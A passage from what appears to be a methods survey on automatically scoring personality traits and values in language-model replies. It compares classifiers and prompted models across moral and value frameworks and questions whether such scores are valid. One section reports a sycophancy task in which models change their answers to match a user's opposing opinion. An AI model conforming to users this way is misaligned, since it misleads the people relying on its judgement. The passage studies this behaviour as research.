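The developer then releases a new version that phrases its answers differently but expresses achievement exactly as often. The scorer wrongly labels some of the new phrasing as achievement, and its specificity falls to 0.7. The measured share becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 45%. Anyone who compares the two versions will conclude that the new one expresses achievement much more often. If specificity fell to 0.40, as estimated for Mistral-7B on the Do-Not-Answer replies, the measured share would be 66%.

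Correcting for known error rates can make the false difference bigger, if the rates come from the old text. The formula can be turned around to recover the true share:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the new specificity of 0.7, this gives 0.15 / 0.5, or 30%, which is correct. The old value of 0.9 gives 0.35 / 0.7, or 50%, which is further from the true figure than the uncorrected 45%.

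Hand-labelling a small sample of replies from the new version would reveal the drop in specificity. In a random sample of 100 replies, about 70 would not express achievement. The scorer would wrongly flag about 7 of these at the old specificity and about 21 at the new one, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

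## Transfer from one framework to another

A classifier with a fixed set of outputs can't score a new framework at all. A model trained on the five moral foundations outputs five numbers for any text, and none of them is a score for hedonism. Suppose a team has scored a subject model's replies on moral foundations and now wants to compare them with survey data on Schwartz's values. It has four options:

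1. Map the old labels onto the new ones, for example by counting "authority" as "conformity".
2. Label some examples with the new values and retrain the classifier.
3. Use a scorer that takes the name of the value as part of its input, such as ValueLlama.
4. List the new values in a prompt to a general language model.

Researchers also combine these options. For example, in Yao and colleagues' CLAVE, only the small model has to learn each new value system.

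### Where label mapping fails

Mapping takes the least work, but related labels in two theories usually overlap only in part. The authority foundation covers respect for leaders and institutions, and Schwartz's theory has no single value for this. It places obedience under conformity and respect for custom under tradition, while power is about having authority rather than respecting it. A reply that tells an employee to follow the manager's instructions expresses authority and conformity, while a reply on how to take over the manager's job expresses power. No fixed rule for converting authority scores will score both replies correctly.

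Some labels in one framework have no counterpart in another. Morality-as-Cooperation, another theory of morals, has seven dimensions: family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) match group to the loyalty foundation and deference to authority, but they point out that the moral foundations leave out heroism, property and duties to kin. Labels with the same name can also differ in meaning. Both theories include fairness, but cheating is its opposite in Moral Foundations Theory, whereas in Morality-as-Cooperation cheating mainly violates reciprocity.

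Labels overlap even within one framework. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the items of three questionnaires. The model linked 4 of 30 items to more than one of the five moral foundations, 12 of 42 to more than one of the seven cooperation dimensions, and 17 of 40 to more than one of Schwartz's ten values. For example, it labelled an item about a man who wants to be very successful and likes to impress people as both achievement and power.

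Researchers can measure the overlap for personality because some people have taken tests from both frameworks. Gjurković and colleagues compared the MBTI types and Big Five scores of the 393 PANDORA users who had stated both. The table shows the closest MBTI match for each Big Five trait and the share of the trait's variation that the match accounts for (the squared correlation).

| Big Five trait | Closest MBTI side | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
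|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Extraversion | 0.75 | 56% |
| Conscientiousness | Judging | 0.58 | 33% |
| Agreeableness | Feeling | 0.55 | 31% |
| Openness | Intuition | 0.43 | 19% |
| Neuroticism | Feeling | 0.34 | 12% |

Even a classifier that always identified MBTI intuition correctly would provide little information about openness. The MBTI has no scale for neuroticism, and its closest match, feeling, is more strongly related to agreeableness.

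### Predicting the Big Five from MBTI types

The overlap can still be useful, because PANDORA has nearly six times as many users with an MBTI type as users with Big Five scores. Gjurković and colleagues trained four MBTI classifiers on users who had reported only an MBTI type. They ran these classifiers on the 393 users with both labels and fitted five regression models to predict Big Five scores from the classifiers' outputs. Then they tested the procedure on the roughly 1,200 users who had reported only Big Five scores.

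The correlations between predicted and reported scores ranged from 0.15 for openness to 0.27 for extraversion. Two of the five predicted traits correlated more strongly with a different reported trait than with their own. Predicted openness correlated at 0.21 with extraversion and 0.15 with openness, and predicted neuroticism correlated at 0.23 with agreeableness and 0.16 with neuroticism. If two subject models differed on such a neuroticism score, the difference could well reflect agreeableness instead.

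Some of the loss probably came from the change of users rather than the change of framework. The classifier's prediction of MBTI introversion or extraversion correlated with Big Five extraversion at 0.52 among users with both MBTI and Big Five labels, but at 0.26 among those with only Big Five scores. People who state an MBTI type often post on forums about personality types, as did the people in the classifiers' training data.

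Gjurković and colleagues got better results when they combined the MBTI predictions with the text. They also added predictions of Enneagram type, from a popular scheme with nine personality types. About 800 of the users had stated theirs. The table gives correlations with the reported Big Five scores.

| Trait | Words and letter sequences only | With MBTI and Enneagram predictions added |
|---|---|---|
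| Openness | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Agreeableness | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Predictions improved for four of the Big Five traits, most for conscientiousness. They did not improve for openness, probably because it overlaps less with the MBTI and because PANDORA has few sensing types. Labels from another framework seem to work better as extra evidence than as a replacement for missing labels in the target framework.

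### Mformer against a prompt

Chen and colleagues built MoVa to test which scorers work on both new text and new frameworks. It has 13 labelled datasets and three questionnaires. It covers Moral Foundations Theory, Schwartz's values, Morality-as-Cooperation and Common Morality, a list of ten rules such as not killing, deceiving or breaking promises. The texts range in length from rules of thumb of about 8 tokens to the much longer model replies in ValEval.

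Chen and colleagues' main comparison, on moral foundations, is between Mformer and GPT-4o-mini. Mformer, an earlier model by some of the same researchers, consists of five RoBERTa-base classifiers, one for each foundation, trained on data from a pool of about 87,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news excerpts. GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, was given a short prompt listing all five foundations and had to return a 1 or a 0 for each. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 of the texts in Mformer's training data. The table gives the average AUC over the five foundations, as Fu and Rizoiu report it from the MoVa results.

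| Test text | Mformer | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (in-domain) | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| Reddit comments (in-domain) | 0.84 | – | 0.80 |
| News (in-domain) | 0.72 | – | 0.68 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Everyday rules of thumb | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot replies | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Psychology vignettes | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

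Mformer outperforms the prompted model on the kinds of text it was trained on, but the prompted model does better on the four new datasets. With five foundations per dataset, Mformer leads in only two of the 20 comparisons, loyalty and sanctity in debate arguments, by 0.02 and 0.01. The vignettes are an easy test for a prompted model because psychologists wrote each one to illustrate a single foundation, so they resemble textbook examples of the theory.

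The exact wording of the prompt mattered little. When Chen and colleagues rephrased the instructions, no AUC on tweets changed by more than 0.01. Adding definitions, worked examples or lists of typical words didn't significantly improve the results, and asking the model to give reasons made them significantly worse.

### How many labelled examples fine-tuning needs

Chen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning improves on prompting alone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 50, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 examples and compared each version with the untuned model on the four new kinds of text.

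The versions fine-tuned on 50 and 300 examples often did worse than the untuned model, especially on sanctity and loyalty. Fine-tuning on 3,000 examples improved results on care, authority and fairness but still worsened them on sanctity and loyalty. The version fine-tuned on 30,000 examples beat Mformer in 17 of the 20 comparisons, but prompting the untuned model worked best of the three in 12.

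Small training sets probably did harm because the model memorised its examples. In the training records for 50 and 300 examples, the loss on the training texts fell to zero while the loss on held-back texts did not. Rare labels make this worse, since only about 17% of the texts involve sanctity, or roughly nine in a set of 50, and a model can easily learn whatever else those nine have in common.

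This experiment used the same five foundations throughout, so it shows how fine-tuning affects performance on new text, not on a new framework. GPT-4o-mini had already learned this widely discussed theory, so 50 examples could add little. A few hundred labels might help more with a framework that was not in its training data. Fine-tuning costs an estimated $0.33 for 50 examples and $39 for 30,000, so labelling is the main expense.

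### Why asking for all the labels at once helps

Earlier studies had prompted models about one foundation at a time, with a separate question for each. Chen and colleagues got significantly better results by asking about all five together, and they explain the gain with an older method called a classifier chain. In a chain, the classifier for each label receives the text and also the labels already predicted:

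ŷₗ = hₗ(x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₗ₋₁)

Here x is the text and hₗ is the classifier for label l. For example, if the chain has already assigned the loyalty label to a comment, later classifiers can use that label as weak evidence that authority is also relevant.

The test of this idea went back to asking about one foundation at a time, but each question included the labels that the joint prompt had produced for the other four. The table gives F1 scores on Reddit comments, with the chain's scores averaged over three label orders.

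| Foundation | One at a time | One at a time, with the other four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Sanctity | 0.26 | 0.35 |

These gains are about as large as those from the joint prompt, which fits the explanation, but other results in the same paper count against it. The foundations are only weakly correlated in the human labels (0.12 to 0.24), so knowing four of them should not reveal much about the fifth. Chen and colleagues also varied the order of the foundations in the joint prompt so that each came first once, and the AUC on tweets barely changed. If the model relied on labels it had already output, the first foundation should have had a lower AUC than the rest.

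Seeing the full list may help the model distinguish each foundation from the others. The wording may also matter, since the single question uses "expresses", while the joint prompt uses "involves" and names each foundation's opposite, as in "Authority/Subversion". For example, a comment that mocks the police involves authority but hardly expresses it.

### Adding a label, or a whole framework

Some psychologists add liberty, the protection of individual freedom against coercion, as a sixth foundation. Mformer has no output for liberty, but Chen and colleagues only had to add it to the prompt for GPT-4o-mini, which then labelled the vignettes with an F1 of 0.97 and a single error. Those figures imply fewer than 20 vignettes about liberty, so this is a small test.

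On the rules of thumb about chatbot replies, the prompt identified liberty about as well as BERT models fine-tuned on that dataset, and better than the human annotators. Chen and colleagues also compare it with random guessing. If a share r of the texts is positive and a classifier answers "yes" at random with probability r, its precision, recall and F1 all equal r, which is 0.19 for liberty. This baseline is easy to beat, since a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 2r / (1 + r), or 0.32.

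For Schwartz's values, Chen and colleagues used three datasets and prompted both GPT-4o-mini and the open model DeepSeek-V3. On ValueNet and ValEval, the prompt defines all ten values and asks whether someone who holds each value would do or say what the text describes, would refuse to, or would be unaffected. On Webis-22, it defines 20 narrower categories and asks only whether each one is relevant. These were the main results:

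- On ValueNet's short scenarios, DeepSeek-V3 reached an accuracy of 0.64, the highest overall. A BERT model trained on ValueNet was still the most accurate on three of the ten values.
- On Webis-22, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.44 on American arguments, ahead of a BERT model trained on such arguments. DeepSeek-V3 did best on arguments from China, India and Africa, although those sets have only 50 to 100 arguments each.
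- On ValEval, the fine-tuned models did best on the original test set. On the out-of-domain replies, both prompted models reached 0.87, the highest accuracy in the comparison.

The ValueNet figure is close to the 64.9% of judgements on which ValueNet's annotators agreed, so inconsistent labels may be holding every scorer back.

The ValEval figure can't safely be compared with results from other papers, because the benchmark has two versions with test sets of different sizes. Chen and colleagues describe sets of 1,000, 800 and 400 replies for Schwartz's values, which fits the later version, but their overview lists 4,472 items. The rest may be training examples. Several methods scored exactly 82.35% on one test set, apparently by always giving the same answer. If that is the out-of-domain set, 0.87 is only a modest improvement over a constant answer.

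The other two frameworks are a harder test, because there is less published text about them for a language model to learn from. For Morality-as-Cooperation, Chen and colleagues used 2,436 ethnographic paragraphs about 60 societies. Here, adding definitions to the prompt did help. It gave the best F1 on four of the seven dimensions, while the plain prompt was best on two and a model based on word counts on one. However, the labels are very rare. Only seven paragraphs are about fairness, so the AUC of 0.96 on that dimension is weak evidence of accuracy. For Common Morality, GPT-4o-mini's F1 scores on the ten rules ranged from 0.41 to 0.95. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well on clear-cut scenarios and worse on ambiguous ones. Both beat random guessing, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare them with a fine-tuned classifier.

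A team scoring replies on a little-known framework, or one of its own, should therefore define every label in the prompt, even though definitions made no clear difference for moral foundations.

### MoralBERT and CHARM

Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *MoralBERT*, a year before MoVa. They fine-tuned BERT-base on tweets, Reddit comments and Facebook posts, with a separate model for each side of each foundation, such as care and harm. One version used domain-adversarial training, in which a second output predicts which platform a text came from and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail, so that it keeps only features that work on every platform.

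MoralBERT with adversarial training had an in-domain macro F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4 with a prompt. When Preniqi and colleagues trained it on tweets and Reddit comments and tested it on Facebook posts, it scored 0.55, about the same as GPT-4's 0.57. Without adversarial training, MoralBERT scored 0.51.

Results for liberty were mixed. On Facebook posts about vaccination, GPT-4 had a macro F1 of 0.62, while MoralBERT, trained on tweets, had 0.39. On tweets about Black Lives Matter and the 2016 US election, MoralBERT, trained on the Facebook posts, had 0.52 and GPT-4 had 0.39. Annotators may well have applied the label differently in debates about vaccine mandates and about policing. If so, the label means something slightly different in each dataset, and the mapping problem also occurs within a single framework.

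Joint labelling helped GPT-4o-mini but hurt MoralBERT. Preniqi and colleagues also tried one model with an output for every label, and it performed significantly worse than the separate models. They attribute this to overlap between the labels. A standard multi-label encoder also computes each output from the same vector, without taking the other outputs into account.

Fu and Rizoiu's CHARM is a Llama-3.1-8B classifier fine-tuned with LoRA on 3,245 tweets in four languages and 30% of the training texts from Mformer's three sources. Annotators had also marked hate speech in the tweets and the words that justified each moral label. In addition to the text, CHARM takes the text's scores on the seven dimensions of Morality-as-Cooperation, which a dictionary-based tool computes. The PANDORA experiment similarly used predictions from one framework as evidence for another.

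On familiar kinds of text, CHARM is clearly better than the MoVa prompt, with an average AUC of 0.91 to 0.80 on Reddit comments and 0.83 to 0.68 on news. On new kinds of text the picture is less clear. These are macro F1 scores, with thresholds that Fu and Rizoiu chose for every model on the same validation data:

| Test text | CHARM | MoVa prompt | Mformer | MoralBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate arguments | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
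| Everyday rules of thumb | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot replies | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Psychology vignettes | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

CHARM beats both older fine-tuned models on all four datasets, but GPT-4o-mini with a prompt beats CHARM on three of them. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so a current model might do better with the same prompt.

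The scores from the second framework had mixed effects. When Fu and Rizoiu removed them, F1 fell on all four sets, including from 0.54 to 0.43 on arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on vignettes. But AUC rose by 0.02 on the two sets of rules of thumb. On those two sets, the scores improved CHARM's yes-or-no labels but did not help it rank the texts.

CHARM also depends heavily on its mix of training text. When it was trained without the Reddit comments, its average AUC over nine test sets dropped from 0.83 to 0.63, and on the vignettes it fell to 0.53, barely above chance. CHARM can't score liberty, which Fu and Rizoiu left out because the datasets treat it inconsistently.

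### A framework derived from model text

All these methods assume that the right labels already exist. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, question this, because psychologists developed Schwartz's theory to describe people. Their alternative follows an old idea in psychology, that a language comes to have words for all the important differences between individuals. Psychologists used to collect such words from dictionaries. Ye and colleagues collect them from what language models write:

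1. A language model extracts short value-laden statements from a large collection of model replies.
2. Kaleido names the values behind each statement, and software counts how often each value occurs.
3. Software removes near-duplicates and keeps the more frequent name.
4. ValueLlama scores 693 test subjects on the remaining values. The subjects are 33 language models, each with 21 different prompts that steer it towards particular values.
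5. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of scores that rise and fall together, sorts the values into factors.

This produced five factors:

| Factor | Typical values | Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
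| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 0.72 |

The consistency figures are somewhat inflated, because Ye and colleagues dropped values that didn't fit a factor well. The factors do seem stable across different questions. When the models were measured with two very different sets of prompts, a model's profile on one set correlated with its profile on the other at 0.87 on average.

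They then compared the five factors with Schwartz's values using the comparative fit index, which measures how well a proposed grouping explains the correlations in the data, with 1 as a perfect fit. The index was 0.68 for the five factors, 0.56 for Schwartz's four higher-order groups and 0.23 for the ten values. Psychologists usually look for at least 0.90, so none of the three fits well. The five factors did slightly worse than Schwartz's values on the root mean square error of approximation, another common measure of fit, where lower is better (0.12, compared with 0.10 and 0.11).

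The comparison also puts Schwartz's values at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues assigned each value in their own list to the Schwartz value with the most similar text embedding, which is label mapping again, rather than scoring the models on Schwartz's values directly. They had also already trimmed their list to suit the five factors.

In a second test, a simple classifier used the value scores to predict which of two models is safer. It was right 87% of the time with the five factors, 81% with Schwartz's four groups and 74% with the ten values. The margins of error, 9 to 16 points either way, overlap. The ten values probably did worse than the four groups because a classifier with more inputs overfits more easily, so some of the five factors' lead over the ten values may also come from having fewer inputs. Safer models tended to score higher on social responsibility, rule-following and rationality,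 and lower on risk-taking and self-competence.

More fundamentally, the factors may describe the scorers rather than the subject models. Equity and equality may belong to the same factor because models that favour one also favour the other, or because ValueLlama gives near-synonyms similar scores regardless of the text. The names of the values also came from a model, Kaleido, which was trained on GPT-4's labels. To avoid this kind of bias, Chen and colleagues left out of MoVa any framework derived from model text. Much of the variation between the 693 subjects may also come from how models act out the values assigned in steering prompts, and unsteered models could vary differently.

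Human frameworks let researchers compare models with people, and they are still used to study recent models. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used Schwartz's values to study models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro. But some of the labels don't fit language models well. Schwartz defines hedonism as pleasure for oneself, and it is unclear what that means for a language model. Neutrality and reliance on evidence, which matter a lot in a chatbot's answers, have no obvious place among the ten values, although the 20-category list used with Webis-22 puts objectivity under universalism. Extending a human list in this way may be enough. The case for a separate framework would be stronger if the same five factors appeared again with a different scorer and without the steering prompts.

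## Whether the scores measure personality and values

Suppose a scorer labels 1,000 replies by a subject model and their average for agreeableness is high. A researcher could draw three different conclusions:

- **Text:** these replies read as agreeable.
- **Tendency:** the model tends to write agreeable replies, including to prompts outside the sample.
- **Disposition:** the model has a lasting disposition that also predicts its conduct elsewhere, for example whether it gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer.

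The claim about the text can be true even if the other two are false. If most of the prompts came from users in distress, almost any model would have sounded kind. Training that rewarded warm phrasing can also give a model a real tendency to write warmly that doesn't predict how it handles a disagreement.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that stronger claims need more evidence. When a model codes text for researchers, its codes mainly need to match those of human coders on examples not used to develop it. A claim about a model's own behavioural patterns also needs stable results across repeated runs and equivalent prompts, and sensible relations to other measures. Lin calls it a category error to support claims about a model with evidence that only validates a tool. Here the scorer is the tool, so even perfect accuracy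 on a test set would support only claims about the text, not about the model that wrote it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | People who don't know the scores rate the same replies similarly | Readers agree with one another but not with the scorer |
| Tendency | Scores hold up on new prompts, rephrased prompts and repeated runs | The ranking of models changes with the choice of prompts |
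| Disposition | Scores predict behaviour in a different kind of task, in a direction fixed beforehand | A simpler measure, such as the refusal rate, predicts the behaviour just as well |

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a score behaves as the theory of the trait or value predicts. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, divide it into three parts. A score has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same trait, discriminant validity if it is relatively unrelated to measures of other traits, and criterion validity if it relates to outside outcomes as the theory predicts. An extraversion score should therefore correlate much more with another extraversion test than with an agreeableness test, and it should also correlate with some outcome such as sociable behaviour.

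### GPV's correlations on 17 models

Ye and colleagues tested the construct validity of GPV, which extracts short statements from replies and scores them with ValueLlama. They measured the values of 17 models with GPV, self-report questionnaires and ValueBench, which turns questionnaire items into requests for advice. Then they calculated how the scores for different values correlate across the models.

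With GPV, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tended to correlate positively and distant ones negatively, as the theory predicts. With the other two methods, almost all the correlations were positive. Ye and colleagues attribute this to response bias, since a model that agrees with most statements gets high scores even for opposed values. They tried to remove the bias by centring the scores within each model, a standard correction in psychology, but the pattern still didn't fit the theory.

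They also chose four pairs of values from different theories that should go together. The table gives the correlation for each pair.

| Pair of values | Self-report | ValueBench | GPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance and discomfort with ambiguity | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.65 |
| Individualism and self-direction | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.61 |
| Indulgence and hedonism | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
| Concern for others and benevolence | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
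| Average | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.57 |

GPV has the highest average by a wide margin, although ValueBench does much better on the last pair. But 17 models are very few for this kind of analysis. A single correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and that assumes the models are independent, when six of the 17 are versions of Qwen1.5.

A single unusual model can also produce a correlation. In the published scores, Vicuna-7B, an old model, is far below all the others on both individualism (−0.33) and self-direction (0.41). Without it, the correlation between these two values falls from 0.61 to −0.04. The other three pairs remain correlated without Vicuna, and the average correlation for GPV drops from 0.57 to about 0.44, which is still higher than the averages for the other methods.

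### Whether the scorer learned the correlations in training

A more basic objection is that ValueLlama learned how values are related during pre-training and fine-tuning, and may use this knowledge when it assigns scores. Ye and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation of GPV's advantage, and present it as a strength because it makes the measurements more coherent. But it is a problem for a test of validity, because the correlations are supposed to provide evidence about the subject models rather than about ValueLlama.

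For example, ValueLlama scores the statement "Enjoy the weekend, you've earned it" once for indulgence and once for hedonism. Because these values are near-synonyms, the two scores will be close whoever wrote it, so a model that writes more such statements than another gets higher averages for both values.

The results don't fully fit this explanation. Concern for others and benevolence are about as close in meaning as any of the four pairs, yet GPV's correlation is lowest for this pair. However, nearly all the models score very high on benevolence (0.87 to 1.00), which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

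A test could separate the two explanations. Researchers would pool the extracted statements from all 17 models, assign them at random to 17 made-up models, and calculate the correlations again. The made-up models don't differ in their values, so any correlation between their scores must come from how single statements are scored or from overlap in their content. Only the part of the original correlation that exceeds this baseline would be evidence about the real models. Ye and colleagues don't report such a test. Researchers could also score one value on half of the replies and the other value on the other half, so that no statement contributes to both averages.

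Comparison with an independent measure avoids the problem. Ye and colleagues ran GPV on 791 blogs by people and compared the results with the personal values dictionary, an established tool that counts value-related words. For Schwartz's four higher-order groups, the correlations between the two measures of the same group were all below 0.1:

| Higher-order group | Correlation between GPV and the dictionary |
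|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.04 |
| Conservation | 0.07 |
| Openness to change | 0.04 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.09 |

Even at the highest of these correlations, the two tools share less than 1% of their variation. For the ten basic values, the highest correlation was 0.14, for achievement, and the correlations for hedonism and power were almost exactly zero. The dictionary's score for power correlated more strongly with GPV's score for achievement (0.13) than with GPV's score for power.

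Ye and colleagues consider the correlations weak but in line with the theory, since most have the expected sign. That is a generous reading. Correlations this weak don't confirm GPV's scores, though they don't show that the scores are wrong either, because word counting makes obvious mistakes. A better comparison would use the bloggers' own questionnaire results or ratings by people who had read the blogs.

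### Predicting which model is safer

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the value scores predict the 17 models' safety, as measured by the benchmark SALAD-Bench. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the scores which of two models is safer. Its accuracy was 85.6% (plus or minus 14.1) with GPV, 67.8% (plus or minus 20.6) with ValueBench and 56.7% (plus or minus 26.0) with self-report, compared with 50% for guessing.

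The margins are wide because the test sets were tiny. Each of the 30 random splits used nine models for training, four for choosing the final version of the classifier and four for testing. Four models form only six pairs, so one wrong answer changes a split's accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. The splits also reuse the same 17 models, so repeating the procedure doesn't add independent evidence.

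The figures are also each method's best result across the 15 combinations of four value systems that Ye and colleagues tried. GPV was most accurate with the Values Survey Module, which comes from Geert Hofstede's research on differences between national cultures. With Schwartz's values alone it was right 73% of the time, and no other combination reached 80%. Picking the best of 15 results on such small test sets will usually exaggerate the accuracy. To measure the exaggeration, researchers would have to test the chosen combination on models that weren't used to choose it.

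GPV had another advantage in this experiment because it scored replies to 100 prompts from the same collection as the safety benchmark, while the questionnaires asked about values in general. Replies to dangerous prompts show fairly directly whether a model refuses. The result supports the claim that GPV picks up a tendency in replies to such prompts. To show that values add anything, the classifier would have to outperform one given only each model's refusal rate.

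### Questionnaire scores against generated text

Convergent validity is easiest to show when a second measure already works. For language models, the obvious second measure is a questionnaire, and some results look encouraging. Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, along with 11 tests of related characteristics. They varied the prompts, for example by adding short descriptions of a person ("I like to remodel homes"), and collected 1,250 sets of answers per model. The evidence that the questionnaire scores were reliable and valid was stronger for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions.

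Serapio-García and colleagues then used adjectives in the prompt to set each trait to one of nine levels. Models with these assigned levels wrote social media posts, and a text-based predictor called Apply Magic Sauce estimated personality from the posts. The researchers compared these estimates with the questionnaire scores and report that the assigned personality carried over into the posts. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, draws the same main conclusions, limited to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

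This comparison is better evidence for the text-based predictor than for any claim about the models' own dispositions. A model instructed to be extremely extraverted can agree on a questionnaire that it loves parties and also write a post about one. The instruction causes both, so the two scores rise and fall together. It is still unclear whether an ordinary assistant's questionnaire answers, given without such an instruction, predict anything about the text it writes for users.

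For each of eight open models, Song and colleagues ranked the model's values and traits by its questionnaire answers, and again by the probability it assigned to prewritten replies. They found little agreement between the two rankings. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Comparison | Schwartz's values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
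| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agree well with each other, which shows that agreement between two similar tests can be misleading. The replies do have some relation to the questionnaires, because human participants found a reply more similar to their own thinking when the values behind it matched their questionnaire results.

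A model with a stable preference for benevolence should tend to favour benevolent replies across many situations. Song and colleagues found no such pattern, which is also a problem for text-based scoring. The probabilities of replies expressing the same value varied about as much as those of replies grouped at random. A reply's probability depends heavily on its exact wording, which could hide a real preference, and GPV's single scores were fairly consistent for several values. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an average describes a general disposition.

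Telling the models to play a person of a certain age, gender, education or political orientation also affected the two measures differently. On the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire, the models' values shifted in roughly the same direction as those of the corresponding groups in the European Social Survey, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). For reply probabilities, the average similarity was −0.03.

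### Questionnaire scores against behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, social bias, sycophancy, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it keeps that confidence when asked again. In the sycophancy task, a model first answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. A change of answer counted as conformity.

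Research on people predicts the direction of the association between each trait and task, such as more risk-taking with higher extraversion. Only about 24% of the associations in the models were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the predicted direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, at 82%, but GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) were not clearly above chance.

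An instruction to be agreeable sharply raised the models' self-rated agreeableness but had almost no effect on their sycophancy. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the higher figures for some of the largest suggest that the gap between self-ratings and behaviour could narrow. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) also reports that personality prompts can change results on capability and safety benchmarks. But a change in behaviour after a prompt doesn't show that the questionnaire score predicts that behaviour.

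Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, object that Han and colleagues used one-sentence personality instructions, and that richer descriptions work better. They add that personality predicts behaviour in such tasks only weakly even in people (correlations are typically 0.10 to 0.20). A model could therefore be about as consistent as a person and still do poorly on this test. This is a fair criticism of the tasks, but evidence that trait scores predict behaviour is still missing.

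More recent work casts further doubt on the questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a set of questionnaires and behavioural tasks and compared them with large human samples. They conclude that the answers depend more on response bias than on any trait. A questionnaire's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the share of items for which the trait and the bias point in opposite directions. For example, a model that agrees with everything will look consistently extraverted if agreement always counts as extraversion, but its answers will contradict one another if half of the items are reversed.

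A coherent profile is therefore weak evidence by itself. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) concludes that models have coherent and fairly stable profiles. It acknowledges that these profiles may reflect common patterns in language, and it leaves validation against behaviour to others.

When a text scorer disagrees with a questionnaire, the error may well be in the questionnaire. For the same reason, agreement with questionnaires doesn't prove that a scorer works, so researchers need other evidence.

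### Recovering a profile that the text was meant to express

Because there is no true score to compare against, researchers can assign one by telling a model to write as a person with certain traits. They then check whether a scorer can recover those traits from the text. This test works only if the text expresses the assigned traits well, and it becomes circular when the generator and scorer are trained on the same data, as they were in BIG5-CHAT.

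Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, added human readers. Four models answered personal questions while portraying an assigned level of a Big Five trait. Eight annotators rated 288 of the answers, with three annotators for each. GPT-4o, used as a prompted judge, rated the same answers with the same instructions, listing clues in the text before giving its judgement. The table shows how well GPT-4o's labels matched the annotators' majority decision, as F1 scores weighted by how common each label was.

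| Trait | Is the trait visible? | Low, middle, high or not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Extraversion | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Neuroticism | 0.63 | 0.50 |

These results support the claim about the text for openness and conscientiousness, but much less for neuroticism. The annotators also agreed least about neuroticism, though their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.59 on whether the trait was visible).

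The texts often did not express the trait level they were assigned. According to the GPT-4o classifier, nearly half of the texts meant to show a level of neuroticism had no detectable sign of it. Most of the models tended to sound calm even when told to be highly neurotic, and several sounded agreeable when told to be disagreeable. If researchers had used the assigned levels as the correct answers, they would have counted some of the generators' failures as the scorer's errors. Molchanova and colleagues also found that 16% of the wording patterns in the texts came from the prompts, so a scorer can get some answers right by recognising words from the prompt.

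### The life-story round trip

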